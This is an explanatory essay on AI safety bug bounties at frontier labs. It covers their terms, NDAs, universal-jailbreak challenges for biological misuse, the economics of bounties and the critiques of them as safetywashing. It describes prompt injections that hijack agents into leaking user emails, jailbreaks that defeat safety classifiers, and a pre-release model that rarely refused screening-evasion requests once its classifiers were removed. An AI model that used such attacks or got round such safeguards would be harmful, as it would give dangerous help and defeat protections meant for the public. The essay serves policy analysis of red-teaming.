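# Whether bounty programmes for AI safety flaws improve transparency and trust in frontier labs

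## How a bounty programme for AI safety flaws works

A safety bounty is money offered to outsiders who report safety flaws in an AI system. A safety flaw is any condition or behaviour of the system that allows harm or breaks its developer's safety policy. For example, text on a web page might hijack an AI agent and make it leak its user's emails. Someone might also jailbreak a model, which means prompting it in a way that gets help its safeguards should block. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, run the main safety bounties.

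People disagree about how much these programmes benefit anyone outside the companies. Supporters say that a lab becomes accountable to outsiders by inviting them to find its flaws. Critics see the programmes as publicity, or as a cheap substitute for proper internal testing and independent audits. Much of the disagreement is about the terms: who may take part, which flaws earn money, who decides, and who may discuss the flaws afterwards.

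### Security holes and safety flaws

Safety bounties grew out of security bounties, which pay for conventional software vulnerabilities, such as a fault that lets one user into another's account. OpenAI has run a security bounty since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The rewards have since risen steeply. An exceptional critical finding can now earn a base bounty of $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

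An engineer can fix a conventional vulnerability by changing the code, then check that the attack no longer works. Safety flaws in a model can rarely be fixed this way, because no one wrote a line of code that makes the model answer a dangerous question, and training it against one phrasing may leave another working. OpenAI gave this as its reason for excluding model safety from its security bounty. In the rules in force in 2024, it wrote that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it directed people who had found jailbreaks to an unpaid feedback form.

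The labs have since found two ways to deal with this difficulty. One is to pay only for safety flaws that behave like ordinary bugs. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for issues that pose a real risk but don't count as security vulnerabilities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a report must describe a design or implementation problem that an attacker could use to cause material harm and that a clear set of steps could fix. The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, and OpenAI told researchers that it wanted to reward bug fixes and could not pay for suggestions for general improvement.

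OpenAI also wants flaws to be reproducible. A prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an AI agent reads and obeys, must work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this far too high a burden, because a flaw that works only once can still do great damage. Simple arithmetic supports this objection. If an injection succeeds one time in ten and the attacker plants it where a thousand agents will read it, it will hijack about a hundred of them while falling far below the threshold.

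Whoever checks the reports does need some way to tell a weakness from a fluke, because models respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. But they could count successes over a hundred attempts without setting a 50% threshold. The detailed rules, as the forum post quotes them, allow for this, since OpenAI will consider high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was no accident.

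The other way around the difficulty is for a lab to write a fixed list of dangerous questions and pay anyone who gets the model to answer them with a single method. Such a method is called a universal jailbreak because it works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic run private bounties of this sort for the misuse of biology, the "B" in CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The fixed list makes it clear what counts as a finding, since a method either gets the questions answered or doesn't, but the problem of how to fix the flaw is as open-ended as it was in 2024.

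### How a bounty differs from other outside testing

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A lab's own staff may do it, or outsiders whom the lab invites. In a bounty programme, the lab pays red-teamers for qualifying results, so a researcher who spends a month and finds nothing usually earns nothing. Third-party companies also run similar contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prize money for people who jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

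Invited testers can also get access that bounty hunters generally don't. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one example. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship model on 26 October, three weeks before its release. One version had no biological safeguards. Another lacked only the safety classifiers, the separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's test on evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

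All the versions with full production safeguards had refused those requests from the start. Someone attacking only the complete system would therefore have met refusals and had no way of knowing that one layer provided nearly all the protection.

In an independent audit, a qualified outside body checks a company's safety claims against evidence, including non-public information, and publishes a conclusion. This goes further than a bounty programme, in which participants attack a target the company has chosen. An auditor might ask whether the company followed its own release policy or fixed what earlier testers had reported, which nobody can establish by prompting a model. SecureBio's assessment has several features of an audit, but it covered only one model and one field of risk.

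At the other end of the scale, a plain reporting channel is an address or form that anyone can use to report a problem without being paid. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which announced the expansion of the company's bounty in 2024, also gave an email address for safety concerns about its current systems. Such a channel can carry the same information as a bounty report, but a bounty also gives people a reason to look for flaws and usually comes with conditions.

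### One report from application to publication

A researcher with a background in biosecurity who wants to be paid to test OpenAI's defences starts by submitting a short form with their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI considers new applicants as they come in and also invites people from a list of red-teamers it already trusts. Anthropic also takes applications on a rolling basis and admits people through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes for others. Some vetting is hard to avoid because participants will be trying to extract dangerous biological information, but it also means that the lab chooses who tests its defences.

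Before seeing anything, the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications under the NDA. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need the company's permission to disclose almost anything else, including the test questions, the details of the classifiers, the names of other participants, and any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already dealt with.

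Anthropic then gives participants free use of a copy of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that ordinary customers face. In the 2024 round, it let them attack a safeguard system it had not yet released, which is more useful to the company because a flaw found before release does the public no harm. OpenAI's April 2026 round covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of its coding tool Codex, so a jailbreak that worked on the same model somewhere else would not have qualified.

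OpenAI has changed the challenge in its bio bounty over time. The first round, in July 2025, had ten questions on biology and chemistry for ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, 2025). Researchers had to find one prompt that got all ten answered from a fresh conversation. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) added the condition that the attempt must not set off the moderation system. Both rounds offered $25,000 for the first complete success and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. By April 2026, there were five questions, all on biology, and the published terms no longer listed the prize for using several prompts.

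In practice, a "universal" prompt is one that works on all five questions, which are a small sample of what a person planning an attack might ask. A prompt that works on all five might fail on a sixth, and one that works on only four might be more dangerous if those four are the ones that matter. Only people who have seen the questions can judge how representative they are, and all of those people have signed the NDA or work for the company.

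Once the researcher submits a report, the company triages it by checking whether it is in scope and new, and deciding who should deal with it. In OpenAI's public programme, the safety and security teams share this job and may move a report from one bounty to the other. This can affect how much the finder earns, because the two bounties have very different maximum rewards. Being first also matters, because Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks and OpenAI's April round reserved the full reward for the first success.

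The company then grades the submissions itself. Anthropic scores answers on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the harmful information is, and reserves the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's standard is closer to pass or fail, though it may give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. OpenAI also decides whether to pay, and how much, in its public programme, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

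After paying the bounty, the lab has to address the flaw. It might retrain a classifier to recognise the jailbreak, or retrain the model to refuse. It then needs to check that the next update doesn't make the old attack work again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this kind of regression testing for its safeguards against cyberattacks, in which the company re-runs jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its defences still cover them. OpenAI also says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Such a system could allow findings from different labs to be compared, which the labs' private rubrics make very hard.

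Publication is the last step, and often it doesn't happen. Under coordinated disclosure, a custom among security researchers, the finder reports a flaw privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. OpenAI's 2024 security rules followed the custom loosely. Researchers had to stay silent until the company authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. In the same rules, OpenAI also promised to credit the first person to report a flaw that led to a change, and not to pursue researchers who test in good faith, a protection called safe harbour. SecurityWeek reports that the public Safety Bug Bounty follows the security bounty's rules with some additions, so these promises presumably apply there too.

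The published terms of the private bounties set no date after which participants may speak, but Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish anything they submit.

### What the companies offer

The ceilings below are the most a single finding can earn. The security bounty is there for comparison.

| Programme | Pays for | Does not pay for | Ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (public, from March 2026) | Hijacked agents and other harmful agent actions; leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information; evasion of account controls and bans | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm | $7,500 | OpenAI; SecurityWeek |
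| OpenAI Bio Bounty (private, NDA; from July 2025, ongoing since July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Attacks on models outside the current scope | $50,000 | OpenAI (2026) |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (private, NDA) | Novel universal jailbreaks of its classifiers that yield detailed information on biological threats | Conventional vulnerabilities, which have their own channel | $35,000 | Anthropic |
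| Google's AI bounty | Harmful "rogue actions" by AI products; leaks of users' data; certain phishing attacks; theft of model parameters | Policy-violating output, including jailbreaks; hallucinations | $20,000 | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (for comparison) | Conventional software vulnerabilities | Model safety issues with no security impact (2024 rules) | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Pogorelec; OpenAI |

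OpenAI's best-paid security finding is worth about 23 times its best-paid public safety finding. Bounty prices partly reflect what else a finder could do with the discovery, and a way into a company's servers is easy to sell, so the gap isn't a direct measure of how much OpenAI cares about each. It may still affect which kind of flaw a skilled person chooses to spend a month looking for.

The public programme also uses "safety" more broadly than a reader might expect. Two of the three listed categories, proprietary information and account integrity, protect OpenAI at least as much as anyone else. The forum post makes this complaint about the proprietary information category. The agent category is most plainly about harm to users.

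Rewards in the private programmes have risen while the programmes have narrowed in scope. Anthropic offered $15,000 in 2024 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as CBRN and cybersecurity. According to the forum post, it paid up to $25,000 in a round that lasted about a week in May 2025 and covered only CBRN. It now offers $35,000, and the programme's questions are about biology. OpenAI doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July 2026, when it made its bio bounty permanent. GPT-5.6 became the only model in scope at the end of that month, and the company said it would tell its researchers of any later change.

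Together, these rules leave some serious flaws without a clear route to payment. One example is a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Google's programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI's public bounty excludes them too, and its private one covers biology. The finder could argue for one of the case-by-case exceptions that OpenAI allows when a flaw leads directly to harm and has a discrete remedy, but jailbreaks are the standard example of flaws without a discrete remedy. That leaves the unpaid channels. According to the forum post, every lab should at least pay for cases where a model gives substantial help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, and it's hard to see an objection in principle. The practical objections are that labs would have to check a very large number of reports and that it's dangerous to invite the whole public to look for these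 flaws.

### Transparency, trust and trustworthiness

Arguments about bounties tend to conflate transparency, trust and trustworthiness. A lab is more transparent if outsiders learn more about how its systems fail and what it does about those failures. Trust is outsiders' belief that the lab will behave well, and trustworthiness is whether the lab deserves that belief.

A bounty programme can change a lab's transparency, the public's trust in the lab, or how much trust the lab deserves, without changing the other two. If a participant finds a universal jailbreak under an NDA, and the lab pays promptly and repairs its classifier, the lab has behaved well and its product is safer. It deserves a little more trust than before, but nobody outside knows this. If a lab announces a large reward and the news coverage reassures readers, but the lab then ignores every submission, public trust has risen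 without good reason. When a lab publishes a long list of every jailbreak it has ever paid for, with the number of days each repair took, transparency improves a great deal, but public trust may well fall.

Any trust that a bounty programme builds is good only if the lab has earned it. Outsiders can judge that only if they see something that a careless lab would find hard to fake. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90% of careful labs and 60% of careless ones would launch a bounty (the figures are invented), news of a launch should raise the outsider's confidence that this lab is careful from 50% to 60%. If careless labs were as likely as careful ones to launch a bounty, the news should not change the outsider's confidence.

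Outsiders could learn far more from what happened after the launch than from the launch itself, since a careless lab would have trouble producing a good record of repairs. Anyone assessing bounties has to ask what outsiders learn, whether they trust the company more, and whether it has given them good reason to.

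## The case that bounties make companies more open and accountable

Safety bounties entered AI policy as one answer to the wider problem that outsiders couldn't tell whether AI developers were following the ethical principles they had adopted. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called for developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable claims that outsiders could test against evidence. The first of its 59 authors, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI. The report compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws and institutions that keep flying safe rather than because of its publicity.

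"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed bounties for bias and safety problems, alongside outside audits, red-teaming and the sharing of incidents. It argued that people outside a company had too little incentive to look for problems in its systems and no formal way to report them. Journalists and civil society groups had been doing much of this work. If a company paid for such scrutiny, more people would try to refute its claims, and the claims that survived would be more credible.

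Two details of the proposal fit badly with the programmes that labs now run. Brundage and colleagues proposed sometimes paying for flaws that had no ready fix, because users benefit from an accurate account of a system's limits, but OpenAI's public bounty accepts only flaws that a clear set of steps could fix. Brundage and colleagues also warned that companies receiving reports in private need an explicit policy for handling them promptly and fairly, as "otherwise such programs will provide little assurance". Even with such a policy, they didn't expect a bounty to prove a system safe, since some flaws are hard to find and too few people may be looking.

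In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), Avin, Belfield and colleagues updated the proposal for the journal *Science*. They wanted developers to be able to "earn trust - if they are trustworthy", and cited cybersecurity as a precedent. Software companies and outside researchers were antagonists at first, but bounties gave the researchers an income and the companies time to fix flaws before they became public. According to Avin and colleagues, this increased trust in companies that took part "meaningfully and continuously", but they gave no measurements of it. Twitter had just offered bounties for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) lists later programmes from the US Defense Department and the organisation Humane Intelligence.

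In 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities made a more detailed and more cautious case in *AI Safety Bounties*. After interviewing people at OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne, among others, it concluded that safety bounties were worth a trial. It expected them to bring new people into safety testing and to produce vivid examples of AI going wrong, which might persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. It expected them to yield only a few new insights into the systems themselves.

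That modesty came partly from OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, which drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and mainly blamed the contest's design.

The think tank recommended three designs, here in its order of preference. The costs leave out staff time.

| Design | Who may take part | Top prize | What becomes public | Cost of a trial |
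|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body sets tests for dangerous capabilities | Anyone | $1 million | By default, every submission that is safe to publish | $500,000 |
| A lab's expert panel judges what people send in | Anyone | $10,000 | Findings, after coordinated disclosure | $50,000 |
| Trusted hunters test a lab's private systems | Invited people | $100,000 | Findings after coordinated disclosure, or nothing | $260,000 |

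OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties most resemble the third design, the only one for which Rethink Priorities would accept complete secrecy. In return, that design would give invited hunters benefits such as being able to fine-tune the model or look at its internal activity. But Anthropic's participants attack a model behind the same classifiers that customers face.

The risks the think tank listed included leaks of sensitive information, testers setting off something dangerous, and staff time that could have gone to better safety work. It wanted organisers to review the dangers every year and to stop if models became too capable for public testing. It also worried that bounties could leave the public less informed, because people who would have posted a jailbreak on social media might submit it privately instead. In early 2023, users publicised the alarming behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's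 Bing chatbot. Akash Wasil argued to Rethink Priorities that the publicity did very little harm and led policymakers to seek out AI safety researchers. The think tank wanted labs to announce a disclosure policy in advance, publish submissions by default and publicly explain any decision to withhold one, so that such warnings would not be lost.

### More testers, and different ones

Supporters expect outsiders to find flaws that a lab's own staff miss, partly because outsiders are more numerous and think differently. The evidence comes mostly from conventional software. Rethink Priorities cites a 2013 study by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, whose data included 31 awards for Chrome bugs that Google considered clever or novel. After one outsider's exploit, Google reviewed a whole component of the browser and found several more vulnerabilities.

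Higher rewards seem to attract better testers as well as more reports. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied Google's July 2024 decision to raise its rewards, by up to 200% for the most serious category. Google then received more high-value bugs, some from veterans who had shifted to the better-paid flaws and some from top researchers new to the programme.

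It's less clear how far this carries over to biosafety bounties, where a useful tester may need to know both biology and how to attack a model. A large number of sign-ups wouldn't show that it does, because fewer than 1% of HackerOne's registered accounts have ever earned a cash prize, according to Rethink Priorities. More testers can also make a product safer without making the company more open, if their findings stay private.

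### A paid alternative to misuse

A bounty gives someone who has found a flaw a legal way to make money from it. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, presents an economic model of a firm with one hidden vulnerability and hackers who differ in how much they could gain by misusing it. The firm and the hackers all search for the vulnerability, and more effort relative to the others raises a searcher's chance of finding it first. A hacker who finds it first reports it if the reward is at least as large as the gain from misuse.

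Suppose the reward is $50,000. Someone who could make only $500 from an attack wouldn't have searched for flaws before, but now does. Someone who could make $30,000 would have attacked, but now reports the flaw instead. Someone who could make $1 million still attacks. In the model, the extra searching is called "protection delegation" and the switch from attacking to reporting is called "attack diversion". If enough hackers switch, the firm gains from a bounty even when outsiders are worse than its own staff at finding flaws.

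In the model, a bounty always makes misuse less likely overall, but the most determined attackers may search harder because the firm relaxes its own efforts. Firms also tend to offer too little. A higher reward would divert more attackers, but the firm would have to offer it to everyone, including people who were never a threat, and others would get some of the benefit. The paper gives the example of Uber, which once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although the top reward listed in its public bounty was $10,000.

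*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a similar race between ethical and malicious hackers. In the model, the best reward for a severe flaw rises with the vendor's loss from an attack and with the attacker's likely profit. It falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar that public recognition is worth to the finder, because recognition is also a reward. This suggests that a lab whose NDA denies finders any public credit should have to offer them more cash for the same effort.

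Applying these models to dangerous AI misuse takes some care. In the models, the vendor sets its reward according to its own losses, but if an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, nearly all the losses would fall on other people. A profit-maximising lab would therefore offer too little. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* also assumes that the firm fixes a flaw immediately after learning of it, but jailbreaks are much harder to fix that quickly. A $50,000 reward is also unlikely to persuade someone who wants a biological weapon to report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

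A bounty could raise the chance that someone well-meaning finds a dangerous capability before someone with bad intentions does. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, made this argument to Rethink Priorities, reasoning that well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably find such a capability anyway. The argument is strongest for flaws that the lab can repair.

A bounty programme that keeps a flaw from criminals also keeps it from the public. Gal-Or and colleagues count control over disclosure among vendors' main reasons for running bounties, since researchers must report privately to be paid. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) traces the term "bug bounty program" to Netscape, which launched one in 1995 with a budget of $50,000 after researchers embarrassed it by publishing flaws in its browser. Researchers had to keep flaws secret to collect a reward.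 Supporters can accept secrecy while the company repairs a flaw, but their case for openness depends on the flaw becoming public afterwards.

### Testers who profit from finding fault

An employee who finds a serious flaw just before a launch makes life harder for colleagues, and a hired auditor may hope the company will hire them again. A bounty hunter, by contrast, is paid only for finding flaws. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that this incentive was one of the largest advantages of bounties over other kinds of testing. It's also the mechanism closest to accountability, because it gives some outsiders a financial stake in proving the company wrong.

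The incentive weakens if the company decides what counts as proof. A lab can dismiss a report as a duplicate or rate it as minor, and the finder may have no way to contest this. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a remedy that the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed for security bounties, in which a trusted third party receives the reports, ranks their severity and makes sure the company pays, while the finder stays anonymous. Rethink Priorities preferred outside management for similar reasons, and thought judges from inside a lab would undo some of the benefit.

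Where no third party enforces fair treatment of researchers, a company's concern for its reputation can partly do so. HackerOne publishes figures on how companies respond to reports and how much they pay, and Wachs notes that word spreads when a firm underpays. A company that cheats researchers may therefore soon lose them. But this depends on researchers being able to share their experiences, and Anthropic's private programme forbids participants to name one another without permission.

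### A promise that is awkward to withdraw

Announcing a bounty also puts a company's reputation at stake. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined "costly signals" as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. One kind is "tying hands", and the brief's examples of it include public commitments to test AI models. People would notice if a lab closed its bounty after a run of embarrassing reports, especially if the lab had called the programme permanent, as OpenAI did with its bio bounty in July.

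A bounty's cost to the lab affects how much it persuades people. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), a study in international relations, found in experiments that each of four types of costly signal could make a promise more believable when the costs were high. Only costs that the sender pays up front and can later recoup also worked when they were low. A bounty's costs mostly come later, each time someone finds a flaw, so this evidence suggests that a cheap bounty wouldn't persuade many people. A lab can also narrow what the bounty covers without formally breaking its promise, and few outsiders would know if the programme were private.

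### Why publication matters more than payment

Supporters can combine these points into an argument about signalling. Ozment explains that buyers can't easily tell secure software from insecure software, so producers can't charge more for security and have little reason to invest in it. Economists call this a market for lemons. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes the same problem among AI agents that advertise their own abilities. When claims have no consequences, good and bad providers make the same ones. They begin to behave differently when the expected loss from being caught exceeds the gain from overclaiming.

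*Three Ceilings* (2026) restates the economist Michael Spence's condition that a signal carries information when it is more expensive for a weaker provider to imitate. A bounty looks promising by this standard because a careless lab has more flaws for people to find, and so would probably pay out more.

In an invented example, a careful lab expects one valid find from a year of running a bounty, and a careless lab expects 20. Each find costs $50,000 in rewards, and a reputation for being careful is worth $10 million. If outsiders treat the bounty as a sign of care, the careful lab gains $9.95 million after paying $50,000 in rewards, and the careless lab gains $9 million after paying $1 million. Both labs therefore run the programme, so outsiders have no reason to think better of either for doing so.

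Now suppose that each lab must also publish every find, and that each publication costs it *L* in lost reputation. With *V* for the value of a good reputation, *n* for the number of finds and *R* for the reward, a lab's net gain is

*V* − *n*(*R* + *L*).

The careful lab gains if $50,000 + *L* is less than $10 million, that is, if *L* is below $9.95 million. The careless lab loses if 20 × ($50,000 + *L*) is more than $10 million, that is, if *L* is above $450,000. Only the careful lab has a reason to run the programme when *L* is between those two figures. The table shows the result when *L* is $1 million.

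| | Valid finds | Pays rewards only | Pays rewards and publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 1 | Gains $9.95 million | Gains $8.95 million |
| Careless lab | 20 | Gains $9 million | Loses $11 million |

This signal depends mostly on publication, since rewards make up only $1 million of the $21 million that the bounty costs the careless lab. Rewards alone could distinguish the labs, but they would have to exceed $500,000 a find, ten times the current maximum for OpenAI's bio bounty. Outsiders would also have to trust that the lab was really paying them.

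*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed that the reward itself is informative, because if a company pays for every vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop, the reward sets a minimum on the cost of breaking the system. But the public needs to know that the reports have stopped, so this too depends on the company disclosing results.

Telang and Wattal's *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors* gives a rough idea of *L*. It found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone reported a vulnerability in its product. If the same held for AI labs, and ignoring the small reward, publication would separate the two labs as long as a good reputation was worth between 0.6% and 12% of the company, which is a wide and fairly believable range. But the study is from 2005 and covers conventional software,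 and a flaw that the lab has already repaired would probably do less damage.

The model also assumes that labs can't influence the number of finds. A careless lab could narrow the scope of its bounty. If it then expected two finds instead of 20, it could publish both at a cost of $1 million each and still gain $7.9 million. Unless someone outside checked, it could also publish selectively or call most reports invalid. A promise to publish is therefore a reliable signal only if the labs' bounties have comparable scopes and their published records are complete.

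Another assumption is that finds have no value to the lab beyond reputation. If each repair saved the careless lab $1 million by preventing an incident, the savings would cancel the cost of publication, and the lab would gain $9 million by joining. Joining would then no longer signal that a lab is careful, but the careless lab would have repaired 20 flaws, which supporters would welcome. Outsiders could also still see from the published record that one lab had 20 finds and the other had one. For the same reason, publication remains useful if a careless lab joins because it wrongly believes that it is careful.

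This case depends on readers interpreting the record sensibly, and Ozment gives an example of how they might not. A company runs a bounty and fixes the four vulnerabilities that people report. A rival with no bounty then advertises that nobody has found any in its product, and customers leave the company that ran the bounty. In the model's terms, the rival has kept its good reputation without running the programme, so the careful lab has nothing to gain from publishing. Avin and colleagues describe a similar problem with sharing AI incidents, where no developer wants to go first unless it can trust its competitors to follow. They suggest that regulators could require everyone to share.

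## The case that bounties are public relations

The signalling argument for bounties depends on labs publishing what outsiders find, but critics point out that labs don't have to. In a private bounty, the lab picks the questions, admits the testers, sets the deadline, grades the answers and decides whether to announce the outcome. A lab with this much control can set a test it will probably pass, and keep quiet if it fails. Outsiders will hear mostly good news, even if everything the lab announces is true.

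A successful bounty round is weaker evidence that a lab is careful if the lab can choose which results to announce. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful lab's safeguards survive 80% of bounty rounds and a careless lab's survive 40%, and that an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be either. If every lab runs one round and always announces the result, news that the safeguards survived should raise the outsider's confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to 67%. Now suppose that every lab runs three independent rounds on slightly different terms and announces only one that went well. The careful lab will have a success to announce 99% of the time and the careless lab 78% of the time, so the same news should raise the outsider's confidence only to 56%. An outsider who doesn't know about the other rounds will still go up to 67%, which is more confidence than the evidence supports.

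OpenAI publicly invites applications for its bio bounty, so it can't easily hide that a round took place, but it can keep the results to itself. When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026, it didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won a prize in the 2025 rounds or whether those rounds had led it to change any safeguards.

Critics can also point out that this kind of publicity is cheap. OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities when *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Even if all six had earned the current maximum of $7,500, the total would have been $45,000. The post suggests that the likeliest explanation for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already robust. But perhaps few people knew about the programme, or OpenAI was defining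 valid finds as narrowly as possible. OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### Bug bounty Botox

The charge that bounties are public relations is older than AI safety bounties. Katie Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs the consultancy Luta Security, has long made a version of it about conventional software. By 2018, she was warning about poorly implemented bounties. Computer Weekly reported her observation that Google searches for "bug bounty" had overtaken those for "penetration testing", the older practice of hiring experts to break into a system.

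*Bug bounty botox* (Moussouris, 2019) described some bounties as "only superficial security performance art". Companies that hosted bounties boasted about how many hackers had signed up, though only a tiny fraction of those hackers ever found much. Moussouris compared this to a phone company advertising speeds that its crowded network can't deliver.

She explained the Botox comparison at the Black Hat security conference in 2022. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounty Botox*, she said many organisations launch a bounty to tick a box, then use non-disclosure terms to keep the bugs secret. "They might pay for them, but they're not fixing them," she said. Such a programme finds real flaws and may satisfy the people it pays, but it doesn't make the product safer.

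Other security researchers have complained that companies use bounties to buy silence. *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* (Schneier, 2020) quotes an investigation by the magazine CSO, which found that the companies hosting private bounties forbade hackers even to mention that the bounties existed. Robert Graham of Errata Security told CSO that the more closed bounties are, "the more they become about marketing rather than security". Anthropic's programme is slightly more open, since participants may say they belong to it.

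Moussouris doesn't oppose bounties in general, but her firm mostly advises against them because most organisations don't have the staff to deal with the reports, as she explained in Trend Micro's *Bounty Smarter Not Harder*. She has also suggested that companies judge their programmes by tracking how long they take to repair flaws of each severity, how often they have to reopen closed cases, and how many people report the same flaw, which is a sign of how easy it is to find.

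Her explanation may fit frontier labs less well than her measures do. A lab that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to hire people to read reports. But a jailbreak has no simple fix, so a lab could take every report seriously and still leave much the same weakness in place.

### Safetywashing and security theatre

Critics of AI companies took some of their vocabulary from environmentalists, who say a company is greenwashing when it misleadingly presents itself as green. Adam Scholl's 2022 post *Safetywashing*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the oil company Chevron, which by Scholl's account spends little on maintaining a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected more people to exaggerate how much they were doing for AI safety as the field attracted money and attention, and proposed calling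 this "safetywashing". A commenter recalled hearing the word among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023) lists the harms of safety-washing. People who wrongly believe that a company has a problem under control do less to prepare for it, and a company that wins approval with a token gesture has less reason to do more demanding work. If a legislator hears about a bounty and stops asking harder questions, the programme might do net harm even though it finds a few flaws.

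The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) uses a related term, "audit-washing", for inadequate audits that let a company "claim credit without doing the work". One example is a privacy assessment Google submitted to US regulators, which suggested perfect compliance over a period when several court rulings went against the company.

Its longest example is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors' 89-page report in 2020 was scathing, but Facebook did not guarantee that it would change its policies, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change the auditors wanted. The audit was poor public relations, since it produced damning headlines and the public learned a good deal from it. But it also suggests that publication alone may not make a company behave better.

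The closest academic version of the charge is about red-teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises. Developers ran five of them on their own models, and the sixth took place at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found problematic or risky behaviour, and none led a developer to withhold its model. Only half resulted in published examples of the harmful behaviour, and developers often described their fixes in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had dealt with the risks.

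Feffer and colleagues worried that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company reassures people that it tested a model without saying what it found or fixed. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning a display that makes people feel safer without protecting them. They also noted that a company's own staff have a conflict of interest if they think it should block a release, while outsiders (who would include bounty hunters) are freer to recommend this but usually have no power to make it happen.

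Feffer and colleagues' six cases are better evidence that outsiders couldn't distinguish serious red-teaming from theatre than that the red-teaming was theatre. They don't prove it was theatre, because a developer that repairs a flaw has no need to cancel the release, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledged that companies may do much more than they disclose.

### The reception of the GPT-5.5 bio bounty

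Many of these complaints came up again when OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bio bounty in April 2026. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the reaction on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, as largely critical. Users objected that the NDA would silence participants and that anyone who signed it would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. They also complained that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a flaw. One user wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

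OpenAI's terms encouraged suspicion. The company reserved the full reward for the first success, so someone who came second could hand over a working jailbreak, receive nothing, and still have to keep quiet about it. A cynic might expect such terms to put off the best testers and let the company boast that nobody had beaten its safeguards. The announcement could also advertise the model, because offering money to prevent biological misuse implies that the model is powerful enough to be dangerous.

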